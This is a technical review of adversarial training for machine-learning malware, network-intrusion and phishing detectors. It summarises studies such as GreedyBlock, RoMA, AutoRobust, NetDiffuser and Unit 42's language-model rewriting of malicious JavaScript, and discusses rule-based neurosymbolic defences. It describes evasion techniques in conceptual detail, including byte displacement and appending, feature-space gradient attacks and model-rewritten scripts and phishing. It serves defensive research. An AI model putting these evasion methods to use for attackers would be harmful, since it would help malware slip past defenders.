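At first, one replacement attack took 4,424 seconds on average. An epoch, or one pass through the training data, needed 55,000 batches of four attacked programs each, so a single worker would have taken about 31 years to complete one. Lucas and colleagues stopped each training attack after at most ten passes through the program instead of 200, fixed some slow code, and shared the work among more than 140 workers on thirteen servers. Sharing the work cut the time for an epoch from several months to between one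 and ten days.

Detectors lost surprisingly little protection when the attacks used in training were stopped early. Training on displacement attacks that made only a single pass cut the success rate of the full 200-pass attack from 90% to 30%, and training on ten passes cut it to 9%. Training on files that grew by 1% also protected against files that grew by 5% nearly as well as training on the larger files did. A developer can therefore prepare for an opponent who puts far more effort into each file than the developer can, at least when the opponent uses the same kind of attack.

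Adversarial training also reduced detection of unaltered malware. The original detector caught 96.1% of it at a 0.1% false positive rate. After a full epoch, the detectors trained on replacement averaged 95.4%, those trained on displacement 94.8%, and the one trained on appending 90.1%. The appending-trained detector therefore missed 99 in every thousand unaltered malicious programs, up from 39 for the original. The loss was greater early in training. After less than a fifth of an epoch, the displacement-trained detectors caught only 89.8%, although they had already gained most of their resistance to attack, so a developer who watched only the attack success rate would stop training too soon.

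Training on stronger attacks can also make a detector much worse. When the researchers trained on appended content of up to 5% of the file instead of 1%, detection of unaltered malware fell to 17%, and the appending attack succeeded more often than before any adversarial training. The detector could no longer separate harmful from harmless programs, so the alarm threshold had to be set so high that most malware went undetected even without modification.

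The US Army Research Office and the National Security Agency helped to fund this work, but it tested only part of what a military scanner faces. The attacks work only on 32-bit programs that have not been compressed or encrypted with a packing tool. The results are therefore little help in judging the threat from repacking, which the mail gateway's threat model allows and which takes an intruder much less work than these attacks.

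### Cheaper training with broken programs

Most of the computation was used to keep the altered programs working. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024), Lucas, Lin and colleagues dropped this requirement, because a detector that examines a file without running it doesn't need the file to work. Their method, GreedyBlock, finds the blocks of bytes that most influence the detector's score and overwrites them with bytes chosen to mislead it, usually leaving a file that can't run. The 2023 experiments had tried a cruder version that scattered the changes through the file, with modest gains and a fall in ordinary detection to 86%. GreedyBlock groups the changes into one to five blocks, much as the displacement and appending attacks do, and alters only one file in each batch. The researchers also used dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the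 input and of the network's internal signals during training so that the detector can't depend on a few bytes.

The table compares their best detector with the most robust ones from the 2023 work. It shows displacement and appending at 5% growth, the strongest setting for each, so the rates are higher than the averages above.

| Trained on | Replacement succeeds | Displacement succeeds | Appending succeeds | Unaltered malware caught | Computation, in days |
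|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Replacement | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 |
| Displacement | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 |
| Appending | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 |

An attacker can choose the method, so the highest success rate in each row matters most. It is 17% for GreedyBlock and 33% for the detector trained on all three attacks. The computation figures for the older methods are estimates of total work. Spread over 140 workers, the 173 days of computation would take a little over one day, so GreedyBlock mainly reduces the hardware needed. It ran on a single server, which a small military unit is more likely to have than thirteen servers. The best model took almost 11 days, so the "hours" in the paper's title describes the quickest models more accurately.

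The 17% is probably optimistic, because the researchers trained 375 detectors with different settings, then chose the best one using the same three attacks and 100 programs they used to score it. Attacking all 375 took several months. They later found that quick measurements, such as the success rate of the appending attack, predicted the full results well. Attacking only the most promising tenth of the detectors would almost always have found the best one.

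### When a quick attack is too weak

Another way to save time is to attack with one large gradient step instead of many small ones. *RoMA* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a task of military interest, working out which state-linked or criminal group a piece of malware came from. The 6,360 samples came from 18 groups and included 109 from APT28, the group that Google's analysts link to LAMEHUG. A model without adversarial training named the right group 90% of the time, but its accuracy fell below 2% under a 50-step projected gradient descent attack.

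Plain single-step training raised accuracy under that attack only to 10%. Four-step training reached 37% but took almost twice as long. RoMA also uses a single gradient step, but first alters each sample with a pattern of changes that has misled the model before, picked from a pool of 50 built up during training. It also rewards the model for representing the original and altered versions of a group's malware in a similar way. RoMA reached 80% accuracy under attack and 91% on unaltered samples, in less than half the training time of the four-step method. Without the pool of patterns, accuracy under attack fell to 14%, so most of the gain depends on finding stronger attacks.

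The same experiments show that testing against only one attack can be misleading. Against a different attack, C&W, the model with plain single-step training scored 85%, nearly as high as RoMA's 88%. A developer who had tested only against C&W would have concluded that single-step training worked.

RoMA's results concern attribution, so they don't show that the method would stop malware from getting in. They also cover only one form of deception, altering a program's bytes. A group that wants to look like another can instead reuse the other group's program outright, and resistance to altered bytes won't help detect that.

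### Attacks learned by trial and reward

Gradients are hard to use for attacking detectors that classify reports of a program's behaviour, because following a gradient may lead to a report that no program could produce. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning instead. Its system, AutoRobust, trains an agent to alter a report through a series of edits chosen from a fixed set. The agent can add entries, such as files opened or commands run, and replace most kinds of entry, but it can't remove any. It earns a reward when the detector classifies the altered report as benign. The researchers then retrain the detector on the reports that fooled it and run the agent again, for 15 rounds.

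The researchers used a type of detector found in a well-known commercial antivirus product, but trained it on their own set of 26,200 programs. Before hardening, the agent evaded it 74% of the time with up to 1,000 edits and 80% with up to 2,000. After hardening with AutoRobust, the rates were 0% and 1.6%. Gradient-based adversarial training left both at about 72%. Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at 99% throughout.

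A detector tends to do well against the agent it has just trained on, so the researchers trained a fresh agent from scratch for the final test. They also proved that a detector resists a given set of edits with probability p exactly when the best possible agent succeeds with probability 1 − p. This is a weaker guarantee than it appears, because nobody knows whether a trained agent is the best possible one. The 0% result means only that the agents they trained found no way to evade the detector.

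The set of changes available to the agent may be too small. The agent could add calls to system functions but not replace them, and a model hardened to tell malware families apart came to rely on those calls more than on anything else. The researchers left out changes to source code, but a state that writes its own malware could restructure the program to make different calls. The malware also came from only three families, chosen because they behave maliciously even without a network connection.

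AutoRobust edits the reports rather than the programs. Altering and rerunning a real program at every step would have taken about seven years, whereas editing reports took 45 hours. The researchers checked by hand, on a few programs, that real malware could produce such reports.

### Do the training attacks have to be realistic?

Training on impossible attacks may leave a malware detector weak against real ones. It would do no harm to security if the detector learned to resist every change to its input numbers, since those changes include every real attack. But training covers only a sample of them, and if the search keeps returning impossible inputs, the detector may improve only against those.

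The failure of gradient-based training in the AutoRobust experiments fits this explanation. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Dyrmishi and colleagues, *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, as evidence that realistic attacks can harden a model much more effectively than unrealistic ones when its features are far removed from the real objects. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that developers should train on all feasible attacks and no others.

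GreedyBlock is a serious counterexample to the claim that only training on working programs hardens a detector against real attacks. Its training files were broken programs, yet its best detector resisted attacks with working programs better than any detector trained on working ones. The comparison isn't clean, since GreedyBlock also used dropout, up to three epochs of training and a search over hundreds of settings, but the broken training files did not prevent a strong result.

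A training attack probably needs to resemble the real one in the features that the detector uses. MalConv processes a block of misleading bytes in much the same way whether or not the program around it runs. An impossible behaviour report, however, may not resemble anything a real attacker could cause. Lucas and colleagues similarly wrote in 2023 that it matters more for a training attack to be similar in approach to the expected attack than to be its most effective version. A developer can therefore train the detector on unrealistic attacks that are easy to produce, but should test it on working files.

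### A stronger attack on hardened detectors

A low attack success rate can also reflect a poor attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) re-examined eight Android malware detectors, most of them hardened in some way. Each detector takes a list of ones and zeros as input. Gradient-based attacks usually produce fractional changes, such as raising a feature from 0 to 0.3, and earlier testers had rounded these to 0 or 1, which often undid the attack.

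Against a detector trained with one of the methods that Al-Dujaili and colleagues introduced, better rounding alone raised the success rate of the C&W attack from 26% to 68%. The researchers then designed σ-binary, an attack specifically for features that are either present or absent. With no limit on the number of changes, it beat the same detector 99% of the time and another adversarially trained one 97% of the time.

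PAD-SMA, the most striking case, combines adversarial training with a second model that looks for tampered inputs. In earlier tests, 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on changes each succeeded less than 17% of the time. The new attack succeeded 36% of the time with fewer than 10 changed features, 90% with up to 50, and 95% without a limit. PAD-SMA also needed much more computation than its nearest rival and misclassified more harmless apps.

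Adversarially trained detectors still held up better than four detectors that relied on spotting tampered inputs when the attacker could make only a few changes. Fewer than 10 changes defeated those four more than 90% of the time, and 20 changes defeated them every time. The advantage of adversarial training is of limited use, though, because an attacker who can make 50 changes has no reason to stop at 10.

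These were white-box attacks on lists of features, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not build and run the altered apps. Some of their successful lists may match no working app, so the rates probably overstate what a real attacker could do. The new results still undermine the earlier claims of robustness, which rested on the same kind of test. They are also a reason for caution about the figures for GreedyBlock, RoMA and AutoRobust, because in each case the people who built the defence also chose the attacks, and a new attack could produce different results.

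### Choosing the attacks, their strength and the mix

A developer who wants to harden the scanner on the military mail gateway must first choose which attacks to train on. The threat model's list of available transformations is the natural starting point, and the results above favour training on several at once. It also helps to reserve at least one kind of attack for testing. If the success rate falls for the attacks used in training but hardly moves for the one held back, the detector has learned to recognise particular tricks. For example, replacement fooled the replacement-trained detector 7% of the time, while appending fooled it 94% of the time.

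The training attack can be too weak or too strong. If it is too weak, the training figures look excellent but a longer attack still gets through, as happened with plain single-step training. The developer can test for this by giving the attack ten or a hundred times more steps than in training, or by training a new attacker from scratch, and checking whether the success rate jumps. If the training attack is too strong, detection of unaltered malware drops at the fixed false positive rate. Before measuring this, the developer has to reset the alarm threshold after each round of training, because training shifts all the scores. It is safer to start with small changes and raise the strength only while ordinary detection does not drop than to start with the largest changes the threat model allows.

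The mix includes λ and the share of attacked files in each batch. The 2023 experiments attacked half of each batch, whereas GreedyBlock altered a single file and kept ordinary detection at 96%. A dip in ordinary detection early in training is normal. If detection hasn't recovered by the end of an epoch, the share of attacked files is probably too high or the attacks too strong.

A detector also needs to train on many different original programs, which is the hardest requirement for a military developer to meet. Lucas and colleagues warn that a detector trained on many altered versions of a few programs could memorise the parts that no attack changes. It would then appear to resist every attack on those programs while learning nothing useful about others. They avoided this by preparing 126,009 programs for attack, far more than a military network is likely to have from its few confirmed intrusions.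 If a detector catches almost all altered versions of its training programs but often misses altered versions of new ones, the developer needs more original programs, because more variants of the old ones won't help.

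## Using generative models to supply training attacks

The attacks in the last section came from procedures that researchers designed by hand, such as moving blocks of code or appending bytes. A generative model can do part of this work by learning from examples to produce new network records, messages or code. Developers keep the outputs that the current detector misses, label them "harmful" and train the detector on them. The training objective stays the same, because the generator only replaces the search for damaging inputs.

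A generator can turn each of a military network's few confirmed intrusions into hundreds of variants, but one trained on only a handful of examples will mostly reproduce them.

### How the generators work

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other, and "adversarial" in the name refers to that contest. The generator takes a genuine attack record and some random numbers, and outputs an altered record. The discriminator tries to tell the generator's records from genuine ones. To produce attacks, developers also score each output with the detector they want to harden, and adjust the generator G to minimise a sum such as

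s(G(x, z)) + μ · d(G(x, z))

Here x is the attack record, z is the random numbers, s is the detector's harmfulness score, d is the discriminator's estimate that the record is fake, and μ is the weight given to realism. If training goes well, the generator's outputs get low scores from both networks. Sometimes the generator instead produces tiny variations on one technique that works, so a million records may contain only one new technique. Researchers call this failure mode collapse.

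A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program repeatedly adds a little random noise to a genuine record:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_(t−1) + √β_t · ε

Here x_t is the record after t steps, ε is fresh random noise, and β_t sets how much noise the program adds at step t. With β_t = 0.02 throughout, 100 steps shrink the original values to about 36% of their size and obscure them with noise. The model learns to undo each step, so it can turn a very noisy record into a realistic one. To produce an attack, developers nudge the partly cleaned record at each step in the direction that most misleads the detector. The next cleaning step tends to remove anything unrealistic that the nudge introduced.

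A language model usually needs no extra training. Developers give it a known threat and ask for a version that looks different but does the same thing. They score the result with the detector, keep it if the score drops, and ask for another rewrite. A simple optimiser also works by trial and error, but a language model can change a whole sentence or function in one step.

None of these methods guarantees a working attack, so developers have to check the output. For code, they can run the original and the rewrite in a sealed environment and compare their behaviour. For a message, a person or a second model has to confirm that it still makes the same request. Network records are the hardest to check, because a record can be internally consistent but may still not match any traffic that an intruder could usefully send. Skipping the check can make the detector worse. For example, if a rewrite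 removes the link and the password request from a phishing message, the result is ordinary mail, and training the detector on it with the label "harmful" will cause false alarms.

### A diffusion model that disguises network records

*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) applies the diffusion method to intrusion detection. The US Army's DEVCOM Analysis Center sponsored the study, but its records came from three public research datasets: about 258,000 from UNSW-NB15, 60,000 from CICIDS2017, and a million from CICDDoS2019, which covers attempts to flood a service with traffic. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

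The attack may adjust only features that aren't closely correlated with others. A clustering program selected 16 of the 39 features in UNSW-NB15, 30 of 77 in CICIDS2017 and 27 of 78 in CICDDoS2019. This replaces the manual selection used in earlier attacks, but weakly correlated features can still depend on each other. For example, the smallest packet size in a connection is treated as changeable, although it can never exceed the mean packet size. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the two are linked but judge the link weak enough for their purpose.

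The restriction also applies only to the nudges, while the cleaning steps recalculate every feature, so a record that began as an intrusion could end up no longer describing one. The researchers compared the statistics of the altered records with those of real traffic and inspected some records by hand, but neither check can show that a record still describes a working attack.

The table gives the detector's accuracy in two of the twelve combinations of detector and data. FGSM is an older attack that takes one large gradient step. MANDA is a filter that tries to discard tampered records before they reach the detector.

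| Detector and data | Attack | Before the attack | Under attack | Under attack, with MANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, UNSW-NB15 | FGSM | 89.1% | 16.4% | 62.2% |
| One hidden layer, UNSW-NB15 | NetDiffuser with FGSM nudges | 89.1% | 65.7% | 46.8% |
| Five hidden layers, CICDDoS2019 | FGSM | 99.8% | 66.0% | 94.3% |
| Five hidden layers, CICDDoS2019 | NetDiffuser with FGSM nudges | 99.8% | 97.4% | 64.4% |

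Against an unfiltered detector, FGSM did far more damage than NetDiffuser in both cases. NetDiffuser did more damage only when the defender added the filter, and accuracy then fell further instead of recovering. The filter must have discarded many records that the detector would have classified correctly and let through many that the detector misclassified.

The paper's headline result, an attack success rate up to 29.93 percentage points higher than that of older attacks, comes from tests on the CICDDoS2019 dataset. "Attack success rate" here means the share of the original accuracy lost after filtering, not the share of attacked inputs that the detector gets wrong. The detector alone kept 97.4% accuracy, so nearly all of the loss came from the filter, and the defender would have done better to switch it off. Accuracy also counts both missed intrusions and false alarms as errors, so these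 figures don't show how many intrusions would get through.

NetDiffuser's records were hard to detect. On UNSW-NB15, a second filter, Artifact, separated plain FGSM records from unaltered ones almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on NetDiffuser's. MANDA did better on them but would be impractical on a busy network. It took 50 minutes to check 2,000 records, so the same workstation would need almost six months to check one day's traffic of ten million connections.

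Records this close to real traffic might be useful for training, because crude gradient attacks do not produce such realistic examples. Kumar and colleagues did not test this. They did not retrain any detectors, and they leave the design of defences to future work.

### What hardening has gained in intrusion detection

Three other recent studies did measure how much hardening helps, although their attacks came from standard attack algorithms rather than a generative model. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) presents LARAR, which extends ordinary adversarial training by measuring how far an altered record shifts the signals in each layer of the neural network. *SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has ten defences and trains a second model to choose one for each record. *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi,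 2026) combines six models and treats disagreement between them as one sign of tampering.

The SAGE figures in the table are F1 scores, and the others are accuracies. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are real, so it is high only when both are high. PGD stands for projected gradient descent. "Injection" adds a little random noise to every feature.

| Data and attack | Defence | Unaltered records | Attacked records |
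|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, PGD | None | 94.2% | 8.9% |
| UNSW-NB15, PGD | Ordinary adversarial training | 94.9% | 28.7% |
| UNSW-NB15, PGD | LARAR | 95.0% | 33.2% |
| UNSW-NB15, average of nine attacks | None | 90.7% | 35.8% |
| UNSW-NB15, average of nine attacks | Adversarial training on PGD | 88.7% | 76.2% |
| UNSW-NB15, average of nine attacks | SAGE | 94.8% | 85.0% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, injection | Six models, no hardening | 98.3% | 54.5% |
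| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, injection | Six models, adversarial training on PGD | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, injection | AMDS | 96.3% | 83.8% |

All three studies attacked only in the feature space and sent no modified traffic, as was also true of NetDiffuser.

Adversarial training more than tripled accuracy in the LARAR experiment, and LARAR added a few more points. But even the best detector misclassified two out of three attacked records. The test was severe, because the attack could shift each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations, three times the largest shift in the experiments by Raj and colleagues.

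LARAR's main novelty may not have caused its gain. The system penalises each layer for reacting strongly to altered records, and training adjusts the weight of each penalty. Both weights began at 1 and ended near −19. A negative weight turns the penalty into a reward, which should have encouraged the layers to react more strongly. They reacted less strongly, which suggests that other parts of the method had a larger effect.

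The two UNSW-NB15 experiments seem to give conflicting results on adversarial training. Against PGD alone, the adversarially trained detector scored 74% in Chen and colleagues' tests but only 29% in Nasir and colleagues' tests. The main reason is probably the strength of the attack. Nasir and colleagues used only a strength of 0.3, while Chen and colleagues averaged over three strengths, the lowest being 0.01. The two groups also prepared the data differently and used different measures.

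SAGE's abstract reports a misleading average improvement of 201% over the best existing defences. On WUSTL-IIoT, the collection of industrial network records behind that figure, the average score under attack rose only from 59.5% to 61.4%. The 201% is an average of relative improvements, and it is dominated by one attack, DeepFool, against which the best single defence scored 2.1% and SAGE scored 40.5%. SAGE did worse than the single defence on five of the nine attacks. Its selector was also trained and tested on the same underlying records, altered by different amounts, so even the modest gains may be overstated.

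In the AMDS experiment, training on PGD did not improve detection of injected noise or of an attack called morphing, which shifts every feature by the same small fraction of its usual spread. Accuracy under morphing was 49% with and without the training. The training may have failed partly because both attacks typically moved features further than the PGD attack was allowed to. AMDS raised accuracy to 84% against injection but only to 55% against morphing, and it brought no improvement on a version of UNSW-NB15 with 190 features.

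GANs have been used in this field for longer than diffusion models. According to Nasir and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues tested a GAN-based training framework for intrusion detection on CICIDS2017 in 2023, and one of the framework's main limitations is the amount of computing it requires.

### Malicious scripts that a language model rewrites

For program code, developers have gone further and put a retrained detector into service. In December 2024, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described using language models to rewrite malicious code in JavaScript, the scripting language of web pages. The team rewrote each script step by step to fool a model that reads scripts without running them. After each step, a behaviour analysis tool checked that the script still did the same thing. According to The Hacker News' *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants*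 (2024), this produced 10,000 new variants.

Far fewer of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged the rewritten scripts than the originals, so the rewriting also worked against other companies' products. The headline of Vumetric's *AI Could Generate 10,000 Malware Variants, Evading Detection in 88% of Case* (2024) gives an evasion rate of 88%, but not which detector failed or at what false positive rate.

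Unit 42 then retrained its own classifier on tens of thousands of rewritten scripts and deployed it in a commercial web filter. According to the team's summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, the work improved detection of malicious JavaScript in the wild by 10%. That could mean ten percentage points or 10% more scripts detected.

The 10% figure is useful because scripts found in the wild come from real attackers rather than from Unit 42's own generator. An improvement on them suggests that the detector learned something beyond its training variants. But the figure doesn't measure how much detection the rewriting removed or how much of that loss the retraining restored. To measure both, a defender needs detection rates for the original scripts, for the rewritten ones before retraining, and for new rewritten ones afterwards, all at the same false positive rate.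 The 10% figure also comes from a vendor reporting on its own product, and any new training data might have produced part of the gain.

Later work by Unit 42 describes an attack that would avoid this defence. A web page obtains its malicious script from a trusted language-model service, then assembles and runs it in the visitor's browser. A scanner that examines the page beforehand has no complete script to classify, however many rewrites it has trained on. Unit 42 recommends analysing behaviour in the browser as the script runs. Training on rewritten files therefore helps most at points such as a mail gateway, where the whole file arrives before anyone opens it.

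### Phishing messages that a language model rewrites

Older filters benefited from the spelling mistakes and clumsy phrasing in many phishing messages, which a language model can remove in one pass. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) tested detectors before and after a language model rephrased the phishing messages. The language model had no examples of what evades a filter. All the detectors were very accurate on the original messages, but every one caught fewer of the rephrased phishing messages. Traditional machine-learning models lost a significant amount of accuracy, while detectors built on language models lost less.

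The attacker in that experiment made the alteration without using the detector's score, and any phisher can now do the same.

Other results are more encouraging. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on harmless mail and ordinary phishing, none of it AI-written, reached an F1 score of 91% on a small sample of 333 targeted phishing messages that a language model had written. A phishing message usually has to get the reader to click, pay or reveal something, so a detector that has learned to recognise such requests may work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

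*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports 94.3% accuracy but an F1 score of only 84.4% in a deployment setting. It also tests its models on phishing from ChatGPT and Llama and on messages altered by four automated attacks, and describes the models as resilient.

There seems to be much less evidence on how much retraining with rewritten messages restores detection than on how much rewriting reduces it. A headquarters that wants to rely on such retraining should measure the recovery on its own mail, because the results for scripts or malware may not carry over.

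### When the detector learns the generator's habits

The main weakness of generated training data is that a detector can learn to recognise the generator instead of the threat. Each generator produces recurring patterns. A GAN may repeat one attack technique, and a language model may favour certain phrases or ways of laying out code. If those patterns appear in every generated attack and in little else, the detector will learn them most easily. It will then do very well on further output from the same generator but may do badly against an attacker who uses a different one.

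*SoK* (2025), a review of phishing written by language models, found that changing only the model that wrote the messages significantly changed the detection rate of every detector tested. A given generator's messages were easier for some detectors to catch and harder for others, so no single generator can serve as the difficult case for all of them. The generators differed mainly in how their messages told the reader what to do. The review recommends detectors that model a message's intent and the action it requests, because rewording the message can leave both unchanged.

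Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect with attack algorithms. They withheld some of the nine attacks while training SAGE's selector, then tested it on all of them. On WUSTL-IIoT, the score against DeepFool fell from 36% to 1% when DeepFool was among the withheld attacks. On Edge-IIoTset, another industrial dataset, withholding the CaFA attack cut the score against it from 71% to 31%. CaFA is designed to preserve the relationships between features, so it is closer than most attacks to what a real intruder could do.

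The researchers describe the system as globally stable because the average over all nine attacks fell by only about one to six points when they withheld three attacks. But the detector would still fail almost completely against an intruder who used DeepFool.

A builder can expose the problem by holding back a generator for testing, just as it can hold back a kind of attack. Suppose the headquarters from the earlier example has 1,000 known phishing messages and three language models from different developers, A, B and C. The builder sets aside 300 of the messages, has A and B rewrite the other 700, and trains the mail filter on the results. All three models then rewrite the 300 reserved messages for the test. If the test reused the 700 training messages, the filter could score well by remembering the originals.

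Suppose the filter catches 60% of each model's rewrites before training. After training on rewrites by A and B, it catches 90% of theirs but only 68% of C's. Detection rose 30 points for A and B but only 8 for C, so roughly three-quarters of the improvement on A and B depended on features specific to those models' rewrites. A builder who tested only on A and B would report a 90% detection rate and expect the same against an enemy whose choice of model is unknown.

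The builder should repeat the test with A held out and then B, since attacks from C may simply be harder to detect. The held-out model should come from a different family than the training models, because two versions of the same model are likely to produce similar attacks. For network traffic, the builder could train on records from a GAN and test on records from a diffusion model. Attacks that people altered by hand are a useful addition in either case.

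The training data should also include harmless mail rewritten by A and B, labelled "harmless". If the two models rewrite only phishing messages, every AI-written message in the training data is harmful, and the filter may learn to block AI-written mail in general. The builder can check for this by measuring the false positive rate on harmless mail that C has rewritten.

If detection of C's messages stays low, adding a fourth or fifth generator to the training data may help, because the filter will find fewer patterns common to all of them. After testing, the builder can train the final filter on all available generators. The held-out results are still the better estimate of how it will perform against an unfamiliar generator.

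## Combining a learned detector with rules and logic

Training prepares a detector mainly for attacks that resemble its training data, which is why the mail filter in the last example did badly on messages rewritten by a language model whose output it had not seen in training. A written rule can also cover attacks that nobody has generated. The earlier printer rule, for example, applies to every program that breaks it, however its author disguised the code.

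In a neurosymbolic system, developers can apply such rules to the neural network's output, build them into its training loss, or add a reasoning layer that weighs the findings of several models.

### Rules applied to the output

The simplest arrangement leaves the network unchanged and checks its output against the rules. How much this helps depends on what the system does when the two disagree. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks, a rule catches 80%, and their errors are unrelated. The combination catches 98% of attacks if either can raise an alarm, but only 72% if both must agree. Requiring agreement also reduces false alarms. If each has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is about 2% when either can raise an alarm and 0.01% when both must agree.

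Defenders with too few analysts therefore have a reason to require both. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes such a system, built by Kalutharage, Liu and Chrysoulas for internet-connected devices. A learned model flags unusual behaviour, and the system then looks for a matching attack pattern in a knowledge graph, a structured store of facts compiled by experts. It discards behaviour that it matches to harmless variation in the graph. The survey reports 97% accuracy and far fewer false alarms, and each alarm includes the name of the matching technique in MITRE's catalogue.

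That is useful to an analyst, but it doesn't make evasion harder. An intruder can now escape by fooling the model or by behaving in a way the graph treats as harmless. Rules add protection against evasion only when they can raise an alarm for an attack the model missed.

### Logic in the training loss

Developers can also penalise a network during training whenever its answers break a rule. Leaving out a further term for how well the two parts work together, the objective in the survey is

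L_total = L_N + λ · L_S

Here L_N is the ordinary training loss, L_S measures how badly the answers break the rules, and λ sets how much the rules matter. Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, but a rule is either true or false. Logic tensor networks, the most common design of this kind in intrusion detection, therefore give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a web page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers. A reasonable rule is "if a request is a cross-site scripting attack, it contains script code". If the network assigns a truth value of a to the request being an attack and b to it containing script code, one simple penalty for breaking the rule is a(1 − b). When a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When both are 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09.

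According to Hakim and colleagues, Grov and colleagues added rules of this sort to an intrusion detector and raised its precision on cross-site scripting from 0.088 to 0.213, while it caught about as many attacks as before. About 21 in every hundred alarms were then real attacks, up from 9. That is a large gain, but most alarms were still false.

It is less clear that this method helps against an attacker. The rules shape the network's parameters during training, but unless the developer also checks them when the detector is in use, an altered input can make the network break a rule undetected. The network also follows the rules only as well as it has learned them on its training data.

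### A reasoning layer that weighs the evidence

A reasoning layer finds the overall verdict that best fits the findings of several models or rules. The usual way to combine independent findings is to add their log-odds. If p is the probability that a file is malicious, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0 means an even chance, a positive value means the file is more likely to be malicious than harmless, and a negative value means the opposite.

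Suppose malicious and harmless files are equally common, so the log-odds that a file is malicious start at 0. An attacker has disguised a malicious file, and the detector gives it log-odds of −3, which alone implies a probability of about 5%. The defender also has two rules, each of which fires on 90% of malicious files and 10% of harmless ones. A rule is therefore nine times as likely to fire if the file is malicious, so each rule that fires adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds. Each rule that does not fire subtracts the same amount.

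| Findings on the disguised file | Sum of log-odds | Probability that it is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | −3 | 5% |
| Detector, both rules fire | −3 + 2.2 + 2.2 = 1.4 | 80% |
| Detector, one rule fires | −3 + 2.2 − 2.2 = −3 | 5% |
| Detector, neither rule fires | −3 − 2.2 − 2.2 = −7.4 | 0.06% |

The two rules together outweigh the fooled detector. To be sure of escaping, the attacker has to make every finding indicate that the file is harmless, which may require several unrelated changes that all leave the malware working. But the table shows that the attacker can often escape with fewer changes. Here it is enough to stop one rule from firing, because that counts as evidence that the file is harmless and cancels the evidence from the other rule. With four such rules instead of two, stopping one would still leave the probability that the file is malicious at 80%, so the protection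 depends on having more rules than an attacker can easily defeat.

The example's even starting odds make the result look better than it would be on real traffic. On the network from the first section, 100 of ten million daily connections are hostile, so the starting value is about −11.5. Two rules that are right 90% of the time would then give the disguised connection only a 0.004% probability of being hostile. A rule must fire very rarely on harmless traffic to outweigh those odds.

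*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) develops a more careful version for road signs. It uses permissive rules, which give a sufficient condition for the verdict, and preventive rules, which give a necessary one. One preventive rule is that a stop sign must be an octagon. If the main network reports a stop sign but a separate shape detector finds a rectangle, the system lowers its confidence in the stop sign.

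In their model, the log-odds of "yes" come to

b ± w* + Σ w_i · s_i − Σ w_j · (1 − s_j)

where b is a starting value and w* is the weight of the main network, added if it answers "yes" and subtracted if it answers "no". Each s is 1 if a supporting model finds what it looks for and 0 if it doesn't. The i terms are permissive and the j terms are preventive. A silent permissive rule contributes nothing, so it doesn't count as evidence of innocence. If the two rules on the disguised file were permissive with a weight of 2.2, silencing one would leave −0.8, or 31%. That is still below an even chance, but an alarm threshold of 25% would catch it, whereas in the symmetric version the file looks 95% safe.

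The system learns its weights from data, and a developer can easily choose the wrong data. On unaltered files, a detector that is right 99.9% of the time should have a weight of ln 999, or about 6.9, which is more than the combined weight of three rules that are each right 90% of the time. If the data contain no attacked files, the system will learn to rely almost entirely on the detector, even when an attacker fools it. The data used to set the weights must therefore include attacked files, as in adversarial training.

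Gürel and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the combination scores higher than the main network alone on a weighted average of ordinary and attacked inputs. In tests on road signs, they report that it beat adversarial training against physical attacks on the signs, attacks with a size limit and kinds of attack that the defence had not anticipated, with similar or better accuracy on unaltered signs. These results are encouraging, but a sign's shape is unusually good evidence. An attacker can't make an octagon look rectangular with a few stickers, and few facts about a program are as hard to change as a sign's shape.

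### Certificates for a whole pipeline

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit changes the answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) extends certificates from a single network to a pipeline of learned models with a reasoning layer on top. The method uses guarantees for the learned models to work out how far an attack could move the final conclusion.

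Suppose a developer can prove that no permitted change to the disguised file will push the detector's log-odds below −3 or the contribution of either of two learned supporting models below 1.8. The sum then can't fall below 0.6, which is a probability of about 65%, so the system is certain to flag the file at a threshold of 50%. The calculation assumes that the attacker does the worst possible damage to every model at once, so unlike an estimate that treats the models' errors as unrelated, it still holds if one alteration fools several of them.

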